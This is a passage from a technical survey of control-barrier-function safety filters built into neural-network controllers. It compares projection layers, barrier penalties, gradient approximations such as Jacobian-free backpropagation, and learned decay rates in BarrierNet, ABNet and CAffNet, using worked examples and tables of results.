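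Computation was also unequal. In the aircraft task, one epoch with the projection layer takes as long as 554 epochs of the bare network. If training time grows in proportion to the horizon, the bare network could train on full 20-second rollouts and still need only about a fiftieth of the time per epoch that the network with the layer needs. Yang and colleagues say that longer horizons help, so a designer with a fixed amount of computing time would probably use some of the time saved to train the bare network on longer horizons.

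A fair experiment would train both designs from the same initial weights, with the same objective function, barrier, α, distribution of initial states and computing time. It would repeat the training with several random seeds and test every controller from the same few hundred initial states. It should also include a network that trains with the filter only for the last part of its training. If this short final phase recovers most of the gain, the designer can avoid most of the computation needed to train through the layer. In reinforcement learning, *CBF-RL* (2025) turns the filter on or off separately in training and in use, which isolates the effect of each.

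Both of Yang and colleagues' tasks are also simulations with exactly known dynamics, so their experiment cannot show whether model error affects training. A network with a built-in layer learns from the results of the layer's corrections, so an error in the model could distort its training in a way that a network trained without the layer avoids.

### Barrier penalties with a filter near the boundary

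Wenceslao Shaw Cortez and colleagues proposed an intermediate design in 2022. It builds on differentiable predictive control, which trains a network to replace MPC by differentiating MPC's cost over a predicted trajectory with respect to the network's weights. The planning happens offline, so the machine only has to evaluate the network. The design adds a barrier function to this training as a penalty. In use, a correction based on the same barrier overrides the network only near the boundary of the safe set. The barrier is a sampled-data one, meant for digital controllers that hold each input until the next time step.

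Yang and colleagues object that networks trained with barrier penalties have no formal safety guarantee. That is true of the network on its own, but Shaw Cortez and colleagues also enforce the barrier online.

Away from the boundary, the machine receives the network's exact output, so it behaves there as it did in training. An ordinary CBF-QP can intervene much earlier. In the full-throttle run above, it begins to act with 12 metres of margin left. Intervening later may require a more abrupt correction.

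Penalties have another advantage for a controller with a single input. A projection layer that is active throughout a rollout gives no gradient, but a penalty still does, because the uncorrected trajectory depends on the network's output. As with an added filter, however, training with penalties does not account for how the corrections affect later cost.

Yang and colleagues' baseline takes nearly the same approach, with penalties during training and a correction during use, though it uses an ordinary CBF-QP for the correction. Its results show that the approach can fail badly, but not how well it works with carefully chosen penalties. Shaw Cortez and colleagues' own simulations demonstrate their method but don't settle how it compares with a built-in layer.

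### Later comparisons

Studies since 2024 hold some of these conditions equal, but each leaves out at least one that matters.

Min and Azizan compared HardNet with a CBF-QP around a hand-designed controller. The HardNet policy adds a trained network to that same controller. They did not test an added filter behind a trained network, although they trained two other networks that would have suited such a test. One was trained with penalties and the other with DC3, a method that moves the output towards the constraints in a few gradient steps. Both appeared to avoid the obstacles at a lower cost than the other collision-free controllers, but they violated the CBF condition, which is stricter than avoiding collisions. A CBF-QP behind either network would have made it safe and might have changed its path only slightly.

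Zhao and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison with CAffNet, because they used the same correction in both designs. On the unicycle task, the network trained with the layer brought the robot near its goal. When they added the layer after a network trained without constraints, the robot got stuck near an obstacle and never arrived. The added filter clearly failed here, but this is a single case, and the network it corrected had not even been trained with penalties.

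In their work on the lighter CAffNet, Zhao and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds on a planar robot with three polygonal obstacles. They added the filter to a network trained with penalties. In the example they plot, this network steers the robot toward a gap between two obstacles, and the filter acts too late to keep it from getting stuck. The network with the built-in layer keeps the robot away from the gap. They report that the robot generally gets stuck more often with the filtered network, but they don't give counts.

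Zhao and colleagues' cost table is harder to interpret. CAffNet's average cost is 226, with a standard deviation of 95 across seeds, against 379 for a CBF-QP with a well-chosen fixed α. The cost measures deviation from a simple command that heads straight for the goal, which the networks learned to imitate. At any given state and for a given α, no command that satisfies the constraints can deviate less than the CBF-QP's, because the CBF-QP minimises that deviation. CAffNet's lower cost must therefore come from visiting different states or from its α, which it learned along with the controller. Zhao and colleagues credit the learned α.

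Chen and colleagues optimise the cost of rollouts but give no table of costs. Their plots show the same controller before and after training, which removes the stable resting points. However, the initial controller is a gain they picked by hand, so the plots compare a trained controller with an untrained one. Training also adjusted the filter's parameters. The proper comparison would be with a gain optimised without the filter and then combined with a tuned filter.

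Walter and colleagues compared built-in safeguards with a more demanding baseline, a policy trained without safety restrictions. The safeguarded policies, trained with gradients from a differentiable simulator, performed as well or better on three control tasks. Their safe sets came from reachability analysis, which computes all the states a system could reach, rather than from CBFs. On the aircraft task, by contrast, even the better layer had 2.7 times the cost of the unsafe network. The performance lost to safety evidently depends on whether the best unconstrained behaviour is unsafe. Walter and colleagues expect an added safeguard to do the most harm when it is, because a policy that has come to rely on unsafe actions has never learned the safe alternatives.

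In the largest experiments with rollout training, Li and colleagues control up to 100 quadcopters at once. They argue that corrections applied after training can degrade performance, but they compare only controllers with the layer built in, not an added filter. For 50 simple robots moving in three dimensions, they trained the same kind of network with the same safety constraints and computed the gradient in different ways. The average running cost was 76 with cvxpylayers, 82 with their own approximate gradient and 118 when they differentiated through every iteration of the solver. These results still matter for interpreting the other studies, because changing only the training method raised the cost by as much as 55%, more than the projection layer's 26% advantage over the added filter in the aircraft task.

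## The cost of training and how it scales

A single projection takes little computation, but training through a projection layer takes a lot because each update must compute and differentiate a projection for every time step of every rollout. Li and colleagues simulate 32 rollouts of 50 time steps per update, which requires at least 1,600 projections. They train their largest system for 5,000 epochs, so even with one update per epoch, training requires at least 8 million projections.

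### Operation counts

Let m be the number of inputs, c the number of constraints and p the number of network weights. Li and colleagues estimate that exact differentiation through the KKT conditions takes on the order of (m + c)³ + (m + c)²p operations per time step and rollout, while their method takes (m + c)p. Their largest system has 100 quadcopters and three obstacles, with m = 400, c = 300 and p ≈ 604,000. For this system, the formulas give about 3 × 10¹¹ operations for the exact gradient and 4 × 10⁸ for their method, a factor of about 700.

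This estimate overstates the computation needed for exact differentiation. Nearly all of the estimated operations come from the term (m + c)²p, which arises only if the software computes the derivative of every input with respect to every weight. Backpropagation needs only the derivatives of the training loss, which is a single number. *Sequential Portfolio Optimizer (SPO-CPU and SPO-GPU)* (2026), which describes a pair of differentiable solvers, shows that one linear solve per problem is enough. The cubic term remains, at about 3 × 10⁸ operations. A solver can avoid most of these if it keeps the matrix factors from the forward pass, as OptNet does. The survey *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers in Neural Architectures* (2024) notes that the operations in the backward solve then grow only with the square of the problem size.

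### Splitting the projection into two easy ones

Li and colleagues avoid the KKT system altogether. They compute the projection with Davis–Yin splitting, an iterative method from 2017:

1. Give each constraint a slack variable sᵢ, the room left before the constraint becomes active. The condition Au ≤ b becomes Au + s = b with s ≥ 0. Collect the input and the slacks in one vector y = (u, s).
2. Treat the two conditions separately. The projection P₁ onto s ≥ 0 replaces negative slacks with zero. The projection P₂ onto Au + s = b is a linear formula.
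3. Starting from any y, repeat the following updates until y stops changing:

z = P₁(y)

w = P₂(2z − y − ζ(z_u − û, 0))

y ← y − z + w

Here z_u is the input part of z, and the term with ζ pulls it towards the proposed input. Li and colleagues set ζ = 0.5. When y stops changing, z = w, so this point satisfies both conditions and its input part solves the CBF-QP.

For the car at 30 m/s with a gap of 60 metres, the constraint is u + s = −0.578 after division by 4.5. With û = 0.5 and a start at y = (0.5, 0), the input part of y goes through −0.04, −0.44, −0.61, −0.64, −0.61, −0.59, −0.578 and −0.575, then settles back to −0.578. If the solver stops once y changes by less than 0.005, the tolerance Li and colleagues use, it returns −0.575, which is about 0.003 above the bound, so the layer is safe only up to the solver's tolerance.

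### Leaving out the inverse

Write T for one pass through the updates, so that the solution satisfies y* = T(y*, θ). Differentiating both sides with respect to the weights gives

dy*/dθ = M·dy*/dθ + ∂T/∂θ, with M = ∂T/∂y,

and therefore

dy*/dθ = (I − M)⁻¹·∂T/∂θ.

Computing the inverse requires a large linear solve at every time step. Jacobian-free backpropagation (JFB) replaces the inverse with the identity matrix, which leaves ∂T/∂θ. In code, the designer runs the iterations with gradient recording off, then runs one more with it on. Memory use therefore doesn't depend on the number of iterations, whereas unrolling the solver stores every iteration.

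The result is a biased gradient. Working through the last iteration shows that JFB replaces the layer's derivative ∂P/∂û with

ζ(I + AᵀA)⁻¹.

This matrix is the same whether or not the filter is correcting the network. It also depends on the units of the constraints, which the exact derivative does not. For the robot touching the round obstacle at (3, 0), A = (−2, 0), and the two derivatives are

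exact: [0 0; 0 1], JFB: [0.1 0; 0 0.5].

Suppose the cost has derivative (q₁, q₂) with respect to the applied velocity. The exact gradient with respect to the proposed velocity is (0, q₂), while JFB gives (0.1q₁, 0.5q₂). Their inner product is 0.5q₂², so a small step against the JFB gradient lowers the cost whenever q₂ is nonzero. The sideways part of the step has the right sign, and the filter cancels the part that points into the obstacle.

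For the braking car, JFB gives a slope of 0.25 where the exact slope is zero. A network with one input therefore gets a training signal even when the filter is active throughout, but this signal is not the gradient of the cost.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

The weights affect many inputs and states at once, so the argument for one robot at one point does not show whether training as a whole reduces the cost. Li and colleagues first prove that T is a contraction, meaning that each iteration multiplies the distance between any two starting points by at most a fixed factor γ < 1. They then bound the angle between the exact and approximate gradients at each state and average over time and starting states. This proves that idealised training approaches stationary points of the cost, which need not be good controllers.

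The assumptions are demanding:

- **Full row rank.** The rows of A must be linearly independent. One of the test systems is a robot with two inputs and three obstacles, and three rows of length two can't be independent. The theorem doesn't cover that experiment or the version with six such robots.
- **Conditioning.** The weights must influence all inputs about equally. The measure is a matrix of sensitivities whose largest and smallest eigenvalues must have a ratio below 1/γ, or a still smaller limit. With γ = 0.9, they may differ by at most 11%.
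- **Weak coupling.** The slack variables must contribute little to the mismatch between the two gradients.
- **Variance.** Gradients from different starting states must not vary too much relative to the average effect of the inputs on the cost. A similar condition limits variation over time.

The coupling and variance assumptions cannot both hold where the filter corrects the network. Together they imply that the exact and approximate gradients have a positive inner product at every state, whatever the direction of q. But if q points straight into an active constraint, the exact gradient is zero, and so is the inner product. The braking car is the simplest example. The theorem therefore does not explain why JFB works at states where the filter changes the network's output.

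Li and colleagues acknowledge that the coupling assumption generally can't be verified analytically, and suggest that it need only hold on average over starting states. Their measurements during training are better evidence, because the inner product of the JFB gradient and the gradient from unrolling stayed positive.

### Up to 100 quadcopters

Li and colleagues tested three gradient methods on groups of robots that must reach targets without hitting obstacles. The velocity-controlled robots move in three dimensions and the acceleration-controlled ones in two. Each cell in the table below gives the average running cost, then the terminal cost, which measures how far the robots end up from their targets.

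| System | States, inputs | JFB | Unrolling | cvxpylayers | cvxpylayers with relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 velocity-controlled robots | 150, 150 | 82.3; 0.75 | 117.7; 15.0 | 75.9; 0.13 | 76.3; 0.12 |
| 1 acceleration-controlled robot | 4, 2 | 0.14; 0.0049 | 0.36; 1.01 | 0.23; 0.0013 | 0.33; 0.0006 |
| 6 acceleration-controlled robots | 24, 12 | 5.19; 0.013 | 5.92; 0.11 | 5.46; 0.0006 | 5.39; 0.0006 |
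| 5 quadcopters | 60, 20 | 23.1; 0.12 | 23.8; 0.07 | failed | 25.4; 0.03 |
| 30 quadcopters | 360, 120 | 172.1; 0.18 | 173.6; 0.89 | failed | failed |
| 100 quadcopters | 1,200, 400 | 795.3; 1.66 | failed | failed | failed |

Only JFB trained all six systems. With 100 quadcopters, it used 2.0 GB of graphics memory, while unrolling and cvxpylayers both exceeded the 16 GB limit. With 30 quadcopters, it used 0.24 GB, compared with 4.0 GB for unrolling and 2.2 GB for cvxpylayers. JFB also took the least time per epoch in the timings that Li and colleagues plot.

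On every system where cvxpylayers converged, it brought the robots closer to their targets than JFB did, with terminal costs roughly 4 to 23 times lower. JFB had the lower running cost on three of those four systems. The training objective adds the two costs with a weight that Li and colleagues don't report, so readers can't tell from the table which method minimised it better. Single runs are also noisy; over several random seeds, JFB's final terminal cost for 30 quadcopters was 0.37 ± 0.28. Li and colleagues say that cvxpylayers is often accurate and fast enough for smaller problems.

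The quadcopter problems are also easier than their size suggests. As Li and colleagues describe them, each constraint involves one robot and one obstacle, never two robots. The squared distance in the CBF-QP is also a sum over robots, so the program for 100 quadcopters splits into 100 separate programs with four inputs and three constraints each. Solving these separately would reduce the cubic term from about 3 × 10⁸ to 34,000 operations. The network still has to coordinate 1,200 states, but the projection does not need a method for large programs.

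Constraints between robots would prevent this split. They also multiply quickly, since 100 robots form 4,950 pairs.

### Cheaper exact gradients

In *A Differentiable Interior-Point Method in Single Precision*, the CBF-QP for seven robots in the plane and three obstacles has 14 inputs and 70 constraints, 21 of which keep pairs of robots apart. The solver saves memory by storing numbers with 32 bits instead of 64. Standard interior-point methods work poorly at this precision because they divide each slack by its multiplier. Near the solution, that ratio approaches zero for active constraints and grows without limit for inactive ones. The new method uses different variables, which keep the corresponding matrix entries between 0 and 1.

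In the tests, the standard method failed in 32-bit precision with more than one robot. The new method trained about as well in 32-bit precision as in 64-bit and allowed batches twice as large. But the networks learned to imitate recorded safe actions, so the experiment did not test gradients through long rollouts.

Batched solvers reduce computing time by solving many programs in parallel on a graphics processor. *CuPIQP* measures how the time divides up when training tunes a model predictive controller for a quadrotor, with 40 solves in each rollout. Forward solves took 60 to 94% of the time, depending on the solver and batch size. CuPIQP's backward passes took only 5 to 6%, even though the solver factorises the matrices again to save memory. JFB would therefore save little time with an efficient exact solver, because differentiation takes a small share of the time and training would still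 have to compute every projection.

On batches of 256 rollouts, CuPIQP's fastest version took 1.24 seconds per update, compared with 5.72 for qpax. Because that version exploits the stages of a planning problem, which a CBF-QP doesn't have, CuPIQP's general dense version is a better guide. It took 4.36 seconds, about a quarter less than qpax. Li and colleagues compared JFB with cvxpylayers but not with batched solvers like these, so it is unclear how much of JFB's speed advantage would remain against them.

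A closed form removes the solver entirely. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning via Closed-form Solution for Log-Sum-Exp Approximation*, merge all barriers into one, with the same smooth function that Chen and colleagues use, and apply the formula for a single constraint. They measured the average solving time per time step during training:

| Constraints | Closed form (s) | Batched OptNet solver (s) | cvxpylayers (s) |
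|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.024 | 0.25 | 1.45 |
| 30 | 0.043 | 0.40 | 2.26 |

The closed form is 7 to 10 times as fast as the batched solver, but it makes the safe set smaller. With Wang and colleagues' smoothing parameter, merging three barriers lowers the margin by up to 0.55, and merging 30 lowers it by up to 1.7. Their barrier is the squared distance from an obstacle's centre minus the squared safe radius. In the worst case, a robot that could otherwise come as close as 1 metre to the centre would have to stay at least 1.24 metres away with three barriers and 1.64 metres away with 30. The closed form also doesn't account for actuator limits, which Wang and colleagues leave to future work.

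### The cost of running the controller

After training, the controller solves one optimization program per time step and computes no gradients. With the time step that Li and colleagues use, it solves about 50 programs in a ten-second run, as many as a controller with an added safety filter.

The best solver for training may not be the best one for deployment. In tests on robot motion problems, an eight-core processor running a conventional solver beat CuPIQP on small batches, and a deployed controller solves only one program at a time. The designer can change solvers after training because the CBF-QP has exactly one solution, which any accurate solver will find. The designer can also set a tighter tolerance than was practical during training, which reduces small violations like the car's 0.003. If even one solver call per step is too slow, the closed-form filter of Mestres and colleagues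 avoids most of the calls.

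## Learning how cautious the barrier should be

The class-K function α limits how fast the safety margin h may fall, so it determines how close to danger a machine can get before the filter intervenes. With α(h) = ωh, a robot h metres from a wall may approach it at no more than ωh metres per second. If the robot's top speed is 1 m/s, ω = 0.1 slows it anywhere within 10 metres of the wall, and ω = 10 slows it only in the last 10 centimetres.

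Zhao and colleagues tested these two values on a planar robot in a workspace 6 units wide, with a top speed of 1 unit per second along each axis. With ω = 0.1, the robot can use up at most 63% of any margin in a ten-second test, because 1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 0.63. None of the controllers, including those with a built-in layer, reached the goal with ω fixed at 0.1, but all of them did with ω = 10. A small ω can also leave the filter without a solution, as when α(h) = h/2 required more braking than the car could produce. Zeng and colleagues attribute such failures to a decay rate that is too low.

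### Barriers that need more than one derivative

In the car-following problem, a barrier can depend on the gap d alone, such as b = d − 5 for a gap of at least 5 metres. The input first appears in the second derivative of b, which means that b has relative degree two.

Wei Xiao and Calin Belta dealt with this case in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (2019). Their high-order CBF is a chain of functions, where r is the relative degree:

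ψ₀ = b

ψᵢ = ψ̇ᵢ₋₁ + αᵢ(ψᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, …, r.

The filter enforces ψ_r ≥ 0, a constraint that is linear in the input. This is the ordinary CBF condition for ψ_{r−1}, so ψ_{r−1} stays nonnegative. That in turn satisfies the CBF condition for ψ_{r−2}, and so on down to b. This argument requires ψ₀ to ψ_{r−1} to all be nonnegative at the start. As *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) points out, the filter therefore makes forward invariant only the set where all of these functions are nonnegative, which may be smaller than the set where b ≥ 0.

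For the car, take α₁(s) = p₁s and α₂(s) = p₂s. Then ψ₁ = 16 − v + p₁b, so the car may not close in on the lead car faster than p₁b. The condition on the input is

u ≤ [0.1v + (p₁ + p₂)(16 − v) + p₁p₂b] / 2.5.

At 30 m/s, the car needs 19.6 metres of full braking to slow to the lead car's speed. The multipliers determine how much spare distance b is left when the filter first restricts a driver at full throttle:

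| p₁ = p₂ | Spare distance when the filter first acts (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 88 | Brakes far earlier than necessary |
| 0.8 | 34 | Needs at most 61% of full braking |
| 2 | 14 | Hits the lead car even with full braking |

With unlimited braking force, every row would be safe. *High Relative Degree Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (2021) makes the general point that any class-K functions work if inputs are unlimited, but the designer must choose them properly if inputs are limited.

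### BarrierNet

BarrierNet, which researchers at MIT introduced in 2021, leaves the choice of multipliers to a neural network. The network receives an observation z, such as a camera image, and outputs a positive multiplier pᵢ(z) for each link in the chain:

ψᵢ = ψ̇ᵢ₋₁ + pᵢ(z)·αᵢ(ψᵢ₋₁).

The network can also output the coefficients of the quadratic program's objective, ½uᵀH(z)u + F(z)ᵀu. The proposed input is then −H⁻¹F, the solution without constraints. The matrix H determines the direction of the correction, much like the weighting matrix that Chen and colleagues trained. The whole network is trained by gradient descent through the quadratic program.

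When the filter overrides the network, the multipliers still receive a gradient, but the proposed input does not. If the car is travelling at 30 m/s with b = 55 and both multipliers are 0.3, the filter caps the input at −0.18. Small changes to a proposed input above the cap have no effect, but raising either multiplier by 0.1 raises the applied input by 0.1. Training can therefore correct a filter that brakes too hard.

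In the 2023 journal version, Xiao, Wang, Hasani and their co-authors tested BarrierNet on merging traffic, robot navigation in two and three dimensions, and driving from camera images. In *ABNet*, Xiao, Wang and Rus (2024) measured how much caution the learned multipliers remove by comparing BarrierNet with a network whose barrier layer has fixed parameters. A wheeled robot had to pass a round obstacle while the network's inputs carried 10% noise. They recorded the smallest margin in each of 100 runs, where the margin is the squared distance from the obstacle's centre minus its squared radius.

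| Controller | Average smallest margin | Worst margin |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | −3.0 | −14.1 |
| Fixed barrier layer | 47.8 | 36.7 |
| BarrierNet | 8.0 | 5.0 |

BarrierNet went much closer to the obstacle without touching it. On a two-link robot arm, the average smallest margin fell from 6.0 with the fixed layer to 0.7 with BarrierNet, again without a collision.

*Learning Differentiable Safety-Critical Control using Control Barrier Functions* (2022) also learns α, but its goal is a filter that carries over to new environments. It trains the constants of an exponential CBF, which is a high-order CBF with linear class-K functions. The tests simulated points moving in a plane, with the second or fourth derivative of position as the input.

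### Driving from camera images

A car that drives by camera has to estimate the quantities in the barrier condition. In *Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the network estimates the car's speed, steering angle and position in the lane, as well as the position of any obstacle. A quadratic program then uses these estimates to compute the acceleration and steering rate. The training set contained about 400,000 images, with labels from a model predictive controller that had access to the true state.

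During training, poorly trained multipliers often made the barriers conflict with the actuator limits, leaving the quadratic program without a solution. Xiao and colleagues therefore relaxed or removed the limits during training and restored them afterwards. They also required the labels to satisfy both the barriers and the limits, so that a network close to its labels would rarely need an input the actuators couldn't deliver. An unfamiliar image can still make the program infeasible, so they suggest another barrier that keeps the state and the multipliers within a range where a solution exists.

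In simulation, the car crashed in 53% of runs without the barrier layer and in 28% with it. When the layer received the true positions instead of the network's estimates, the crash rate fell to 3%. Most of the crashes with the layer therefore came from errors in estimating positions from the image. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the remaining 3% came from errors in the car model and from violations between time steps.

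They also drove a full-size Lexus on a snowy test road. Most obstacles were virtual cars inserted into the camera's view, and for safety they ran only a few tests with a real parked car. They plot two of the obstacle tests. In one, both controllers avoided the obstacle, and BarrierNet left more room. In the other, the uncorrected controls would not have avoided the car in front, but the layer steered around it. These tests show that the system runs on a real car, but they are too few to estimate a crash rate.

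### Averaging several barrier layers

Noisy images make BarrierNet's output jump about. *ABNet* combines several BarrierNets, called heads, and applies a weighted average of their outputs,

u = Σ wₖuₖ, with wₖ ≥ 0 and Σ wₖ = 1.

Each head has its own proposed input and its own last multiplier, but all heads share the earlier multipliers. The safety proof depends on this sharing because it makes every head enforce a condition on the same function ψ_{r−1}. Multiplying each head's inequality by wₖ and adding the results therefore gives a valid condition for the weighted average input. The last multiplier in this condition is the weighted average of the heads' last multipliers.

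If the heads chose all their multipliers separately, their average could be unsafe. Suppose one head uses p₁ = p₂ = 1 and another uses p₁ = p₂ = 9. They enforce

b̈ + 2ḃ + b ≥ 0 and b̈ + 18ḃ + 81b ≥ 0.

With equal weights, the average input only has to satisfy b̈ + 10ḃ + 41b ≥ 0. When this holds with equality, b oscillates around zero, so the machine can enter the obstacle even though either head alone would have kept it out.

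Xiao and colleagues tested the system on simulated driving from images, with 100 runs per controller. They repeated the test with noise of up to 50% of the image values.

| Controller | Crashed | Passed the obstacle | Crashed, heavy noise | Passed, heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 6% | 94% | 31% | 69% |
| Fixed barrier layer | 4% | 39% | 1% | 37% |
| BarrierNet | 3% | 33% | 23% | 37% |
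| ABNet, 10 heads | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

In this test, BarrierNet usually avoided a crash by braking hard and stopping in front of the obstacle, so it rarely got past. Under heavy noise, it crashed far more often than the fixed layer. Xiao and colleagues attribute the crashes to badly learned multipliers, which let the car get so close to the boundary that it crosses over between time steps.

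ABNet steered around the obstacle every time. Averaging reduces noise, but it may not explain the whole improvement, because another way of merging BarrierNet policies got past the obstacle in only 35% of runs without heavy noise. The comparison also omits a single BarrierNet as large as the ten heads combined. In the published version of *ABNet*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) put the barriers into a closed-form model.

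*PoSafeNet* (Wong, Xiao and Rus, 2026), the group's next system, also avoids the quadratic program. It corrects the proposed input for one constraint at a time, using the closed form for a single barrier. Training sets one multiplier per constraint, which stays the same in every state. A later correction can undo an earlier one, so the designer specifies which constraints matter more and the layer handles those last. Where the designer sets no order between two constraints, the safety proof assumes that correcting for one never violates the other. Wong and colleagues say their driving task may break this assumption, and they treat safety on that task as an experimental result.

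### Learning α from whole trajectories

Miao and colleagues train Opt-ODENet without a reference controller to copy. They use a function V that decreases as the unicycle approaches its target, and their loss penalises every moment of the rollout at which V decreases more slowly than a chosen rate. Gradient descent adjusts the network and the slope κ of a linear α together. A slope that delays the unicycle therefore raises the loss, even if each of the safety layer's corrections is small.

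| Setting | Mean error | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed κ = 5 | 0.362 | No |
| Fixed κ = 10 | 0.254 | No |
| Learned κ = 13.38 | 0.204 | No |
| CBF-QP added after training | 0.709 | No |
| No CBF-QP | 0.159 | Yes |

Adding the filter after training more than tripled the error compared with the built-in layer and the learned slope. The benefit of learning κ is less certain. Both fixed values are below the learned one, and the error falls as κ rises, so a fixed slope of 13 or 15 might have worked as well. When κ is a single constant, trying a few values is a practical alternative to learning it.

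A second task shows that a larger slope isn't always better. The fourth car in a line of five must stay about 6 metres behind the third without getting too close to the fifth. The barriers have relative degree two, so each needs two multipliers. Miao and colleagues report three pairs of constants: 2 and 1, 60 and 900, and the learned pair 18.6 and 96.04. The first two pairs match the sum and product of two equal multipliers, which are 1 for the first pair and 30 for the second. The learned pair would match two multipliers of 9.8 if 18.6 is a misprint for 19.6.

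Training failed with multipliers of 1, probably because the fourth car had no input that satisfied both barriers. With multipliers of 30, the car stayed safe but spent less time at the desired distance than with the learned values. The possible misprint matters because no real multipliers have a sum of 18.6 and a product of 96.04. A condition with those values would let the margin oscillate through zero, as the average of two unlike heads would. BarrierNet avoids this because its network outputs the positive multipliers themselves.

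### Choosing the decay rate at run time

The filter can also adjust α while the machine is running, without any training. An optimal-decay CBF-QP, which Zeng and colleagues developed in 2021, treats the multiplier ω as a second unknown:

minimise ½‖u − û‖² + ½q(ω − ω₀)²,

subject to L_f h + L_g h·u + ω·α(h) ≥ 0.

Here ω₀ is the preferred multiplier and q is the penalty for departing from it. For the car at 30 m/s with a gap of 60 metres, the ordinary CBF-QP had no solution with α(h) = h/2. With ω₀ = q = 1 and a proposed input of 0.5, the optimal-decay program raises ω to 1.81 and applies an input of −0.71.

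Zeng and colleagues proved that the program has a solution at every state strictly inside the safe set. *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* (Ong, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to the boundary, where the multiplier has no effect and the condition is Nagumo's ḣ ≥ 0. Ong and colleagues show that, with unlimited inputs, a designer only needs to confirm that L_f h > 0 at the boundary states where L_g h = 0. The designer no longer has to search for a suitable α.

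With limited inputs, the program can have a solution at every interior state and still not guarantee safety. Suppose the car is travelling at 28 m/s with 10 centimetres of margin left. Even under full braking, the margin falls at 2.46 metres per second. With α(h) = h, the program still has a solution for any positive margin, because ω can be set to 2.46/h, but the car crosses the boundary about 0.04 seconds later. The flexible multiplier only delays infeasibility until the car reaches the boundary, when it is too late to brake.

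### Learning the controller and the barrier term together

CAffNet-Lite, the lighter version of Zhao and colleagues' CAffNet, replaces α(h) with α̃(x)·α(h). The state-dependent multiplier α̃ is a second neural network trained together with the controller. The CAffNet projection then enforces the resulting barrier condition and the actuator limits without solving a quadratic program.

Zhao and colleagues also ran optimal-decay programs on the planar robot, again measuring cost as the deviation from a command that heads straight for the goal.

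| Controller | Deviation cost |
|---|---|
| CBF-QP, ω = 0.1 | 1,095.1 |
| Optimal-decay QP, ω₀ = 0.1 | 574.2 |
| CBF-QP, ω = 10 | 378.7 |
| Optimal-decay QP, ω₀ = 10 | 378.7 |
| CAffNet-Lite, learned multiplier | 226.0 |

None of these controllers violated a constraint. Letting the quadratic program adjust ω nearly halves the cost when ω is poorly chosen but doesn't lower it when ω is well chosen. CAffNet-Lite's average cost is about 3.6 standard errors below that of the well-tuned CBF-QP, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though the test used only five seeds. A more serious possibility is that a different fixed ω would perform better than the well-tuned one, because the two values tested differ by a factor of 100 and Zhao and colleagues report no results for ω above 10.

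A good α cannot correct a network that steers toward the wrong place, such as the one that drove the robot into a gap between two obstacles, where the added filter left it stuck. A more cautious α would have made the filter act earlier, but α does not move the resting points that a filter creates, at least in the simpler systems that Mestres and colleagues analysed.

Zhao and colleagues also trained both versions of CAffNet to keep a simulated fixed-wing aircraft inside geofences, which are virtual walls in the air. The aircraft has three inputs, so the lighter version has fewer candidates to check. Both versions satisfied all the constraints. The lighter one ran faster but had a higher average cost after the same number of training epochs.

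### What keeps a learned barrier safe

Above all, the learned term must be zero at h = 0. If a network replaced α(h) with h + 0.5, the condition at the boundary would be ḣ ≥ −0.5, and the machine could leave the safe set with h falling at a rate of up to 0.5. Multiplying the network's output by α(h) prevents this for any weights, because α(0) = 0.

The multiplier must also stay bounded near the boundary. Zhao and colleagues assume that the learned term is locally Lipschitz in h. If this term never exceeds L·h along a trajectory, for some constant L, the margin h shrinks no faster than α(h) = L·h would allow and never reaches zero. The choice ω = 2.46/h in the braking example breaks this requirement because ωh stays at 2.46 however small h becomes.

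This argument also covers CAffNet's jumps, because every Filippov solution satisfies the CBF condition at almost every moment, which is enough for the bound on h.

Learning how cautious the barrier should be still requires a valid barrier to start from. At every state on the boundary, some input within the actuator limits must satisfy ḣ ≥ 0, and no learned term can create such an input where none exists. With several barriers, a single input must satisfy all of their conditions at once.

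In a high-order barrier, only the last multiplier in the chain can change freely. The function it multiplies is zero on the boundary it protects, whereas the earlier multipliers define that boundary. With the car at 30 m/s and b = 55, p₁ = 0.3 gives ψ₁ = 2.5, which is safe. If a new camera image makes the network lower p₁ to 0.2, ψ₁ jumps to −3 and the car is outside the set that the theorem covers, though neither car has moved. The proof in *ABNet* treats the observation as constant within each time step, so it does not cover jumps between steps. A designer can avoid these jumps by keeping p₁ fixed, or by making it a smooth function of the state and including its rate of change in the condition.

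If noise pushes the machine outside the safe set, a positive multiplier forces the margin to recover, while a negative one lets it fall further. BarrierNet requires positive multipliers, but Zhao and colleagues do not require α̃ to be positive, so their guarantee covers only machines that start inside the safe set.

### What imitation teaches the barrier

BarrierNet, ABNet, PoSafeNet and CAffNet-Lite all learn by imitation in these experiments. Their training loss compares the applied input with a reference command at each state, so it reflects an action's long-term effects only if the reference already accounts for them.

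The reference controllers differ a lot in how far they look ahead. For driving, the model predictive controller planned 20 time steps ahead, so its commands reflected some foresight. For the wheeled robot and the arm in *ABNet*, the reference commands came from quadratic programs with high-order CBFs. A network that copied those commands perfectly would reproduce a filter that optimizes only the current step, and it would be as cautious as the designer had made that filter.

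Imitation may also fail to determine the multipliers. If the proposed input already matches a safe reference command, every multiplier large enough to leave that input unchanged gives the same loss, so the multipliers get no gradient. Training then does not keep them small enough for states where noise corrupts the proposed input. This may have contributed to BarrierNet's crashes under heavy noise.

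In the planar task of Zhao and colleagues, the reference command ignores the obstacles. At any state inside the safe set, a larger multiplier makes the barrier less cautious and permits more inputs, so the closest permitted input either moves nearer to the reference or stays the same. The loss therefore rewards only less caution. The training states are random samples rather than rollouts, so the loss doesn't penalize the later consequences of correcting late. Opt-ODENet's loss does, because the multiplier affects every later state of the rollout.

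## Reinforcement learning with the filter in the environment or in the policy

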